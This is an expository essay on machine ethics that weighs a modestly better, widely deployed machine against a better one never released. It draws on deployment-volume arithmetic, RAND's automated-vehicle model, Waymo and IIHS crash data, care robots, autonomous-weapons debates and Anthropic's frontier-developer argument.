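# Whether a slightly morally desirable machine that is deployed is better than a more moral machine that never is

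## The comparison and its terms

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how machines behave towards people and how engineers might build them to behave well. Much of its literature is about design, but another question is whether a widely used machine that behaves slightly better than what people now rely on is better than a machine that behaves far better but that nobody uses. This comparison has no standard name and is not usually traced to any one author. It comes up whenever a developer could release a modest machine now and has a better one that will not be released.

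The comparison is between two hypothetical assistants designed to advise people on personal dilemmas, such as whether to go back to a violent partner or stop a dying parent's treatment. People consult Machine A a billion times, and it prevents one serious harm in every 10,000 consultations compared with whatever they would otherwise have relied on. Machine B would prevent fifty in every 10,000, but its developer never releases it.

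The figures are invented, but assistants of this general kind exist. Neuman (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, notes that current language models (programs that generate text in answer to a user's request) already advise users and explain social conflicts to them. He gave models from eight companies seven questions about their own moral principles and five classic dilemmas. Their answers were broadly similar and emphasised fairness, the particulars of the case and minimising harm. This test shows how the models talk about ethics, but not how many harms any of them prevents, which is the figure the example depends on. Advice is also only one of several uses. *Machine Morality and Moral Progress* also discusses decision support in the courts, where algorithms in some cases predict reoffending better than judges do.

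The *moral quality* of a machine is how well it would behave, by a stated moral standard, in the situations it would meet if people used it. Because the definition is conditional, B has a moral quality even if nobody uses it. The example uses a crude standard, by which fewer serious harms is better. It assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a serious harm, although, as *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) points out, nobody yet knows which normative theory is correct. The rates are net, meaning harms averted minus harms caused, so an assistant that averts three harms and causes two in 10,000 consultations scores the same as one that averts a single harm and causes none.

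*Deployment volume* is the number of morally relevant decisions or conversations that a machine handles in real use, not the number of users or copies sold. A reaches its volume of one billion if ten million people each bring it a hundred dilemmas. A request for a soup recipe doesn't count. B's deployment volume is zero.

The *baseline* is what would have happened in the same cases without the machine. One user would have asked a sister for advice, another would have used a search engine or a rival assistant, and another would have had no advice. Both rates in the example are measured against the baseline, so neither means much unless the baseline is specified.

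### Three things "better" can rank

Someone who prefers the more moral machine may not disagree with someone who prefers the deployed one, because the first may be ranking machines and the second outcomes.

Ranking the two machines is easy, because with the same 10,000 users B prevents fifty harms and A prevents one. Ranking real machines would be harder. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor proposes gathering evidence about a machine's ethical competence as we do about a person's, by comparing its decisions with human decisions or by asking it to justify them. He prefers justifications because people so often disagree about the decisions themselves. That preference looks less safe now for language models, which Neuman finds can produce detailed and rhetorically sophisticated accounts of their own apparent reasoning. A model might therefore justify poor advice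 very well. Moor also expects competence to vary between areas, so B's lead over A in personal dilemmas may not carry over to, say, allocating hospital beds.

The outcome is what happens in the world. Here A seems better, because it prevents about 100,000 serious harms and the undeployed machine prevents none. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a discussion of consequentialism and artificial moral agents, explains that one can compare states of affairs by their value in this way without using the concept of right action. But A may not be better overall, because the figure covers only what happens inside the billion consultations. If A's success keeps a better machine off the market, or persuades people to trust machines with matters they should keep to themselves, those effects are part of the outcome too.

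What a developer or regulator ought to do is a separate question. Consequentialists answer it by looking at the outcome, because they also hold that the value of an action's consequences fully explains what makes the action right. Anyone who rejects that thesis can accept that a world with A contains less harm and still deny that releasing A is right, for instance because the developer would have to mislead users about how good the advice is. Moor draws a similar distinction between a machine's competence and the decision to use it. A robot may be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, and she may still, with good reason, prefer to decide for herself.

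The "ought" in this third ranking applies to people. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* argues that the autonomous systems engineers can build today do not have moral obligations in the sense that people do. If so, it makes no sense to blame B for not being deployed or to credit A for being deployed. The comparison also takes B's absence as given, whereas a developer who owns both machines can release A, B, neither, or A this year and B the next.

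Hardly anyone who accepts the figures would dispute the first ranking, and the second is largely a matter of evidence. People who agree on all of that can still part ways over the choice. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, hold that where there is no consensus on the ethically correct behaviour in some domain, society should not allow machines to function autonomously there. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, take issue with this position. A decision not to act has a moral dimension as well, they argue, and whoever keeps a machine out of use forgoes all of its advantages, such as the traffic accidents that autonomous cars could avoid. The two sides need not differ about how any particular machine behaves. They appear to differ about whether a benefit withheld counts against the person who withholds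 it in the way that a harm done counts against the person who does it. (The Andersons' rule may not even reach the two assistants, whose users make the final decision themselves.)

### Which machines the question covers

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. According to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, such a machine takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgments on its own, and acts on them in new and complex situations without a person steering it in real time. Formosa and Ryan sort these machines using a widely cited scheme of four types, which Moor (2006) set out in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* and returned to in later essays. Moor counts software as well as hardware among his "robots", and he does not exclude a computer that serves as an ethical adviser, so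 both assistants fall within the scheme.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. The robotic camel jockey is a more serious example, since it reduced the need to exploit children as riders in Qatar.

An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose design takes ethics into account, usually through safety or security measures. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. The cash machine behaves as an honest clerk would, but nothing in its program represents honesty.

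An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, whereas the cash machine merely acts according to ethics. Formosa and Ryan's bare-bones example is a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with the fewest, because its program treats maximising total happiness as the right thing to do. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version now, but leave open whether anyone should.

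A *full ethical agent* also has the features that people usually attribute to one another, including consciousness, free will and intentionality (having mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human, and no machine is known to qualify.

The borders between the types are unclear. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. They use the plainer term "ethical machine" instead. Formosa and Ryan reserve "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full agents, arguing that nobody disputes the case for safe and reliable machines. Their usage fits the definition above, since a cash machine does not itself take honesty into account, although its designers did.

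It is less clear where today's assistants belong. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, regards most current AI applications as implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of safety constraints that engineers have hard-coded, and he describes explicit agents as still largely a research programme. His reason fits a content filter better than a chatbot that answers a dilemma its developers never saw. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially an explicit agent if it can adjust its behaviour to novel situations. The classification also depends on which of Moor's definitions is used. In the later essay, an explicit agent has general principles of conduct, whereas Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, asked only that it should "at least act as if it had" them, and added that the line between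 implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree. A good conversational assistant plausibly meets the 2007 definition, but nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it meets the later one. Developers are probably under pressure to build explicit agents in any case, if Sparks is right in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine which is both generally intelligent and good has to make moral judgments of its own.

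The comparison between A and B depends little on settling this, because the question arises for all four types. It requires only that using the machine changes what happens to people. The two machines could be cockpit alarms, or robotic jockeys, one passable and bought by every stable, the other far gentler and bought by none. Full ethical agents may add another term to the comparison, the machine's own interests. Formosa and Ryan argue that a conscious machine with free will would seem to deserve rights similar to those of people. If so, a decision to release or shelve it would also have to take its interests into account.

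The types also don't rank machines by moral quality. Moor describes unethical members of the lower types, such as a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of junk mail. He also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which compares dates correctly until 2000 and misleads its users from then on, so the same code is a good ethical-impact agent in 1999 and a bad one in 2000. A well-made alarm may prevent more deaths than a machine that reasons badly about ethics. So the example would still work if B were an implicit agent and A an explicit one.

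### Degrees of deployment and of improvement

"Deployed" can mean anything from a research demonstration to general release. In a research demonstration, a machine handles test cases and nobody relies on the result. Much of machine ethics is at this stage. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field and found 49 papers on 48 ethical machines, and a paper could qualify merely by describing a system in enough detail for someone to build it. A limited trial has real users but restricts the place, group or period. The Japanese government, for example, introduced special zones for testing robots, which Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge mention in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* when presenting a paper on robots and the law. Chatbots that anyone with a phone can use are in general release.

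In the running example, B is never used, even in a trial, so it prevents no harms. Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. A superior machine in a trial of 20,000 consultations would already prevent about a hundred harms at B's rate. A trial would also provide evidence of whether that rate is accurate. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), which counts chatbots as robots, argues that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate. If that is right, a figure for a machine that has never been used in such a practice is a forecast. The example stipulates that B would prevent fifty harms per 10,000 consultations, but a developer with an untried prototype could not be sure of its rate.

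"Slightly desirable" is also ambiguous. It can mean better than the baseline, which is what users would otherwise have relied on, or only better than no advice. Suppose 10,000 people face a dilemma. Ten come to serious harm with no advice, nine with an assistant's advice, and six with a sensible friend's. The assistant prevents one harm in 10,000 compared with no advice, but for people who would otherwise have asked the friend, it leads to three more. The two meanings coincide only for users who had nobody to ask. Machine A is stipulated to be better than the baseline. To claim the same for a real product, a developer has to show that its advice is better than what users would otherwise have had, not just that it does some good.

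Even when a machine is compared with human beings, the result depends on which human beings are chosen. Anderson and Anderson think that machines that behave more ethically than most humans would surely be better than leaving people to go on doing terrible things to one another while they slowly gain in moral understanding. Moor asks whether a machine can justify its decisions as well as *good* human decision-makers can. A machine may well pass the Andersons' test and fail Moor's. Moor himself relaxes the standard where the people now in charge are doing badly. His example is the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, when he considers the relief effort to have been dangerously incompetent. He suggests that a robot with little common sense might do an adequate job there, which may be all that the situation requires. The same robot could make matters worse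 if it replaced a well-run relief agency, even though its moral quality would be unchanged.

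## The argument from deployment volume

However well a machine would behave, it prevents no harm while nobody uses it. The *volume argument* starts from that premise and adds a rule for counting. The good that a machine does is its average improvement over the baseline multiplied by its deployment volume:

V = N(q − b)

The good a machine does is V = N(q − b), where N is the deployment volume, q is the average moral value of the outcome per case when people use the machine, and b is the average value per case at baseline. Machine A has an enormous N and a small but positive q − b, so its V is positive. Machine B has a far larger q − b but an N of zero, so its V is zero. A therefore does more good than B.

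In the running example, V is the number of serious harms prevented. A's V is 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000, and B's is 0 × 50/10,000 = 0. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise or one of the numbers, the most important of which is B's deployment volume of 0.

### The break-even point

Suppose B's developer relents and releases it to a small group. B draws level with A at 20 million consultations, because 20,000,000 × 50/10,000 is also 100,000. That is a fiftieth of A's volume. If B's users brought as many dilemmas each as A's do, 200,000 of them would be enough, against A's ten million. In general the two machines do equal good when

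N_B / N_A = (q_A − b) / (q_B − b)

so the share of A's volume that B needs depends only on how their improvements compare. A's popularity can be as great as one likes, and B still needs only 2% of it.

The same ratio applies to time and to probability. If both machines would handle the same number of consultations a year, and A stays in service for fifty years, B could arrive 49 years late and match A's whole record in its single year of use. Likewise, a 2% chance that B reaches A's full volume is worth as much, in expected harms prevented, as A's certain billion consultations. The word "never" therefore carries most of the argument. A developer who says that B will never come out, and means only that it probably won't, has not shown that A does more good. The chance has to be below one in fifty. (These sums assume that releasing A rules out releasing B, and that A stays as it is for as long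 as people use it.)

The break-even share is also sensitive to A's improvement, which is smaller than B's and easier to get wrong. If A actually prevents half a harm per 10,000 consultations, B needs only 1% of A's volume to break even. If A is slightly worse than what its users would otherwise have relied on, a billion consultations multiply the harm.

### What the volume should count

Companies and researchers usually report AI assistant use in users or messages, and neither is N. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reported that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending OpenAI's assistant 18 billion messages a week, a number that has probably grown since. They classified 1.9% of a sample of messages as relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to the dilemmas in the running example. That would be roughly 340 million messages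 a week, or a billion in about three weeks, though one consultation usually takes several messages.

A wider definition gives a much larger number. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of February 2025. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's own models sorted the conversations. Removing those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values left 308,210, or about 44%. Few of these can have been dilemmas of the kind people bring to Machine A. Helping someone word a complaint, for example, means balancing politeness and firmness, which is a value judgment of a sort, but it is hard to see a serious harm depending on it.

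The two shares differ by a factor of more than twenty, even allowing for the different assistants and for one share counting messages and the other conversations. Either could be used to calculate N, as long as q − b is averaged over the same cases. Adding many trivial conversations raises N but lowers the average improvement, so V stays the same. It would be a mistake to take the improvement from serious dilemmas and the volume from everything people type.

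Road traffic is easier to count. Every mile carries some risk of a crash, and the police record most of the serious ones.

### RAND's model of automated cars

The most developed calculation of this kind is about cars. In 2016, more than 37,000 people died on American roads, and Mark Rosekind, then head of the federal road safety regulator, asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves built a model at the American research organisation RAND to answer his question, and describe it in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017).

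The user of the model supplies assumptions about how much people would drive in a future without automated cars, how quickly conventional driving becomes safer, when automated cars arrive, how fast they spread, and whether they lead people to travel more. The user also sets how safe automated cars are at first and later on, and whether owners can upgrade the ones already sold. The model then calculates road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. In the formula's terms, N is the miles that automated cars drive and q − b is the deaths they avoid per mile, and both change every year. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of its inputs.

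RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares a permissive policy, which lets people buy automated cars that are just 10% safer than the average human driver, with strict policies that hold the cars back until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in the near term in most cases and in the long term in all of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the permissive policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, compared with waiting, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the conditions least favourable to early release, the long-term death tolls were about equal. In the most favourable, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

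RAND works through two cases over fifty years. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. Most buyers are wary, and the cars take forty years to account for 80% of all miles travelled, but by 2035 they are about 90% safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars don't go on sale until 2040. Buyers trust them sooner and they account for 80% of miles within thirty years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

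This seems to conflict with the break-even calculation, in which a much better machine could arrive 49 years late and still match the earlier one. The results differ because the early cars improve. A rough reconstruction assumes that the cars' share of traffic grows in a straight line, that human drivers would otherwise cause the same number of deaths every year, and that the early cars' safety advantage climbs steadily from 10% to 90% between 2020 and 2035. By 2070, the early cars have then prevented about 21 years' worth of road deaths and the late cars about 11, which is nearly the same ratio as RAND's. If the early cars' advantage instead stays at 10% for the whole fifty years, they prevent only 2.4 years' worth of deaths, and the late cars save more than four times as many lives despite the twenty-year delay. A car that never improved would have to be about 45% safer from the start to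 save as many lives as the late one.

The modest car is the better choice in RAND's example because it improves. Kalra and Groves expect this because the software learns from experience on the road, which small test fleets with safety drivers gather slowly. Learning from use accounts for a fairly small part of the gain in the example, though. Nearly perfect cars are available by 2040 even under the strict policy, only five years after the early cars reach that level. Most of the gain comes from buyers starting to switch twenty years sooner under the permissive policy, which matters because they take decades to replace their cars under either one.

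Kalra and Groves also compare deploying now with deploying later, not with never deploying, since the strict policy still saves 580,000 lives. If the better cars never arrived, the comparison would be 1.1 million lives saved against zero, and the answer would be obvious without a model. Their work supports the related claim that a modest machine released early can do more good than a better one released late. In their example, the two machines are also the same product at different ages. If Machine A could be relied on to turn into Machine B after fifteen years, the choice between them would largely disappear.

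Early release won in the long term in all 500 scenarios, but this result is less decisive than it sounds. The scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not forecasts, and the reconstruction suggests that few if any of them paired an early car that stayed at 10% with a nearly perfect late one. Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they are slightly better than people. She told RAND that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could stop the whole industry and cause more deaths than anything else, and that the right policy is probably somewhere between the extremes.

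Some evidence supports her worry. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name two crashes that were each enough to damage public confidence and shut down a company's programme. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Each time, a single crash reduced N to zero, regardless of the average. A slightly safer fleet would give the public many more such crashes to react to. If cars that were 10% safer had replaced every human driver in 2016, more than 33,000 people would still have died, and people could have blamed a machine for each death.

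RAND also discloses that while Kalra was working on the report, her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company he had co-founded, and that he had earlier been an engineer on Google's driverless car project. It says that neither he nor those companies influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed and funded by RAND's supporters and operating income. The tie matters less than it would if the calculation were confidential, because anyone can change the assumptions and see how the result changes.

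### Waymo's safety record

Kalra and Groves published their model before anyone could check it against much real driving. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, now reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On the same page, the company cites RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect.

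Waymo's analysts compared its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. They took human crashes from police records, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted the number of human injury crashes for the roughly one in three that people never report. Against this benchmark, they found that Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

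Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, the formula gives 271.3 × (3.77 − 0.67) = 841, the same number of injury crashes the company says it has avoided.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so outside analyses are worth more. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers, and their preprint covers 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and counted the maybes against the companies.

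This left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not determine how serious seven of the 64 crashes were, but if all seven had injured someone, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been about 72% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

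The mileage in this study comes from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough of it to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't need mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types for automated cars and human drivers. If automated cars are especially good at avoiding collisions at intersections, those collisions should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and they do. This method can't show how often automated cars crash overall.

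Waymo and the IIHS paper report nearly the same percentage reduction in injury crashes, but they differ much more on the amount of good done. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS paper's is 1.49, partly because only Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the busiest districts. The IIHS paper also reports fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than Waymo does. Over 271.3 million miles, the IIHS rates would imply about 330 injury crashes avoided, compared with Waymo's 841. The formula uses the difference between the human and Waymo crash rates, which can't be calculated from the percentage reduction alone.

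Some critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human fleet, which includes old vehicles and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. Insurance data counter the part of this objection about old vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which found that bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest models.

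Teoh and colleagues accept that their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people do drive rather than how well they could. They consider both comparisons legitimate and warn that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than humans. For the volume argument, the ordinary driver is the more relevant comparison, at least where a robotaxi replaces one.

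According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has a broader complaint that a company's aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity, playing down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. This bears on q because a standard that counts only injuries and airbag deployments leaves out streets blocked by stalled cars, and someone who cares about such things would score Waymo lower. Traffic jams seem very unlikely to outweigh an 80% fall in injury crashes, but they might outweigh a 5% fall.

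The evidence is also limited in scope. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. David Harkey, the institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The record is also still too short to show whether the cars save lives, which is RAND's own measure. At the fatal crash rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would be expected to have only about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test, and it publishes no separate figure for deaths.

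Automatic emergency braking is a better real example of Machine A than Waymo's cars, which are much safer than the baseline but deployed in small volume. Infobae puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles, and all the driverless miles Waymo has ever reported amount to less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo, which mentions automatic braking as a point in its own favour, says it roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the system prevents about one crash in eight. If that held for injury crashes too, cars with the system would need to drive less than seven times Waymo's mileage to prevent as many. If only one American vehicle in five had it, those vehicles would cover that distance in about a day. (It would take longer in practice, because people crash less often on an average road than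 in the dense districts where Waymo operates.) The volume argument seems right here, since a modest device in ordinary cars can do more good than a much better driver in a few thousand.

The record gives less support to the idea that a machine must be widely used while it is still mediocre in order to become good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier comparison that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. After 38 times as many miles, the figure is 82%. The methods have changed and the company has moved into new cities, so the cars may well have improved a good deal in between. Still, the developer achieved most of the improvement with a small fleet, without having to sell the public cars that were only 10% safer.

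### When the improvement is small

Extra use can cancel a small improvement more easily than a large one. The formula assumes that each case the machine handles would have occurred anyway, but some trips take place only because a robotaxi is available, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate, but Teoh and colleagues point out that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population as a whole. A reversal is unlikely for a car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, since the fleet would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced. If the car were only 10% safer, about 11% more driving would cancel the gain. The same could happen with Machine A if people began to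 consult it about matters that they would otherwise have left alone and that would have turned out well.

A small improvement is also harder to detect. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety, and this is hardest to tell for the cars that the permissive policy would admit. A researcher needs to observe at least about 350 of a car's crashes to distinguish, at the usual 95% confidence level, a car that is 10% safer than human drivers from one that is no safer. That takes about 95 million miles if all police-reportable crashes count, at the rates Teoh and colleagues found, and more than 17 billion miles if only fatal crashes count. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need over eighty years to drive 17 billion.

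The effects of advice are even harder to measure, because nobody files a report when advice goes wrong. Suppose that ten in 10,000 people come to serious harm without an assistant, and nine in 10,000 do with an assistant. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 1.5 million people in each group, and researchers would have to find out what happened to every one of them.

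## What the deployed machine replaces

On most trips, a robotaxi replaces an ordinary human driver. In nursing, war and AI development, people disagree about who would do the job otherwise, and sometimes about whether anyone would.

Suppose a company sells a robot that watches over care-home residents at night. In homes that use it, 30 of every 1,000 residents have a fall each year that nobody discovers until morning. The figure is 20 in homes with a carer on duty, 45 in homes that rely on an older alarm, and 80 in homes with nobody awake. For every 1,000 residents, the robot therefore leaves 50 fewer on the floor overnight each year if it fills an empty post, 15 fewer if it replaces the alarm, and 10 more if it replaces the carer.

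Adam Poulsen, who has co-written with Anderson and Anderson, wants care robots for places that lack human carers, and expects a worldwide shortage of carers to make them necessary. The robot is a gain in those places, but the homes that would save the most money by buying it are those that now pay someone to stay awake. If all the homes are the same size and five of every six robots replace a carer, the harm in those five homes cancels the gain in the sixth. The baseline can also change after the sale. A home that would have recruited a carer the following year gains from the robot for one year and is worse off in every later year.

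### Robots and soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He doesn't believe such a weapon could be perfectly ethical in battle, but he is convinced that it could behave more ethically than soldiers. If it did, fewer civilians would die, and he suggests in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that there may then be a moral imperative to use it.

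Arkin has several reasons for expecting this. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. Engineers can leave out anger and fear, and can add sensors that people lack, such as through-wall radar. A robot could also combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Arkin thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to existing expectations, which may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their offences, which might deter some of them.

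Most of Arkin's evidence is about the soldiers. He cites a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's office questioned soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. These figures suggest that the baseline is low, but they don't show that a machine would be better. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed.

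Another of his figures complicates the argument. In a study from the Second World War, only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned the 15% figure, but if it is even roughly right, soldiers often didn't fire when they lawfully could have. A robot that never broke the law but fired whenever the law allowed might therefore kill more people, including bystanders, than the soldiers it replaced.

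In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey replied that there was no evidence that machines could tell combatants from civilians as well as soldiers can. He pointed out that Arkin's software depended on sensing systems that other people had yet to develop. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so this part of the reply is now dated.

Sharkey's other point doesn't depend on the state of the technology. He distinguishes choosing the least destructive munition from deciding whether to attack at all. Suppose a school with 200 children is near the target, and targeting software selects a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of one that would have killed them all. The software has saved 150 children compared with the other bomb, but the strike has still killed 50 who would have lived if the attack had been called off. Software that is good at choosing munitions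 may be no use for deciding whether to attack, which requires someone to weigh the military advantage against the children's lives.

Arkin accepts that peace is always preferable, and says his argument applies only once human restraint has failed. But robots may affect how often it fails. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow argues that governments will go to war more readily if their own troops aren't killed. He also imagines soldiers who kill either two or three civilians for every ten combatants. If robots killed two and soldiers killed three, 50% more fighting would cancel the robots' advantage.

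Sparrow's main objection is that human soldiers are the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others typically kill three. It is reasonable to expect soldiers to comply perfectly with the rules that protect civilians, even though they seldom do. Sparrow argues that sending in a machine likely to break those rules is defensible only if the eventual number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

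Sparrow's standard seems more persuasive against a soldier's excuse than against a commander's choice. A commander who must send either a platoon that will probably kill three civilians or a robot that will probably kill two can't make the platoon perfect by demanding it. Respect for the civilians might even require her to send the robot. The standard is more persuasive if she could also send nobody, or if she had neglected the platoon's training.

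Some defenders of autonomous weapons add that civilians would prefer robots to human soldiers. Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced, because the attacking army has in effect told civilians that it will threaten them with soldiers unless they let it risk their lives with robots. A preference between two threats can be rational without justifying either one. The same problem arises outside war, since anyone who controls the alternative can make almost any machine look like an improvement.

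Sparrow nevertheless accepts that robots might prove more reliable than people in restricted settings, such as against aircraft, tanks or warships in a defined area. He still objects that killing someone, even in war, should involve one person recognising another, which doesn't happen when a robot selects the target. Amanda Sharkey (2018) thinks it unwise to rely on dignity alone as an objection, because other weapons compromise it too. A court can also try a soldier but not a robot, and Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who should answer for an atrocity that a robot commits.

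In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro describes an alternative missing from Arkin's comparison. If software can recognise civilians better than a soldier can, an army could have it advise the soldier instead of letting it decide when to fire. The robot would then have to outperform a soldier who has the same software, which is harder than outperforming one who doesn't. But Asaro concedes that a poorly trained person who hurriedly approves targets from a list may be no better than an automaton, so in practice this baseline isn't always higher.

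Arkin and Asaro also disagree about whether a world without autonomous weapons is a possible baseline. Arkin thinks their use is inevitable, except perhaps if international law forbids it, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban. Asaro calls the assumption of inevitability "pernicious" because it makes a ban look pointless before anyone has debated one. He notes that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions may not have eliminated those weapons but have made them harder to produce at a profit. In practice, the two are closer than this suggests, since Arkin supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards and even then would confine them to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers.

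### Safety-focused developers at the frontier

Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company's founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, explains why the company builds AI anyway. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic argues, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It calls this a "calculated bet". *Core views* adds that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so people who want to study them need access to such models.

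This argument compares the deployed machine with one that a worse developer would build. It assumes that powerful AI is coming "regardless", which excludes the alternative in which nobody builds it. The constitution concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. So Anthropic claims only to compare well with the alternative it thinks likely. That is a reasonable position for a small newcomer, which has to accept its competitors' behaviour as given. It is harder to defend for a leading company, whose products and plans are part of why others call powerful AI inevitable.

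Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Core views*, finds it unpersuasive about risk because it doesn't discuss incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to go faster, and that the company needs to explain at length why it would resist them. He also complains that the company doesn't discuss how its actions will affect other laboratories. Both complaints bear on how the company's machine compares with what would exist without it. If the safety-focused developer comes under the same pressures as its rivals, it may end up much like the developer it was meant to displace, and if it spurs them on, staying out would have been a better alternative than it supposed.

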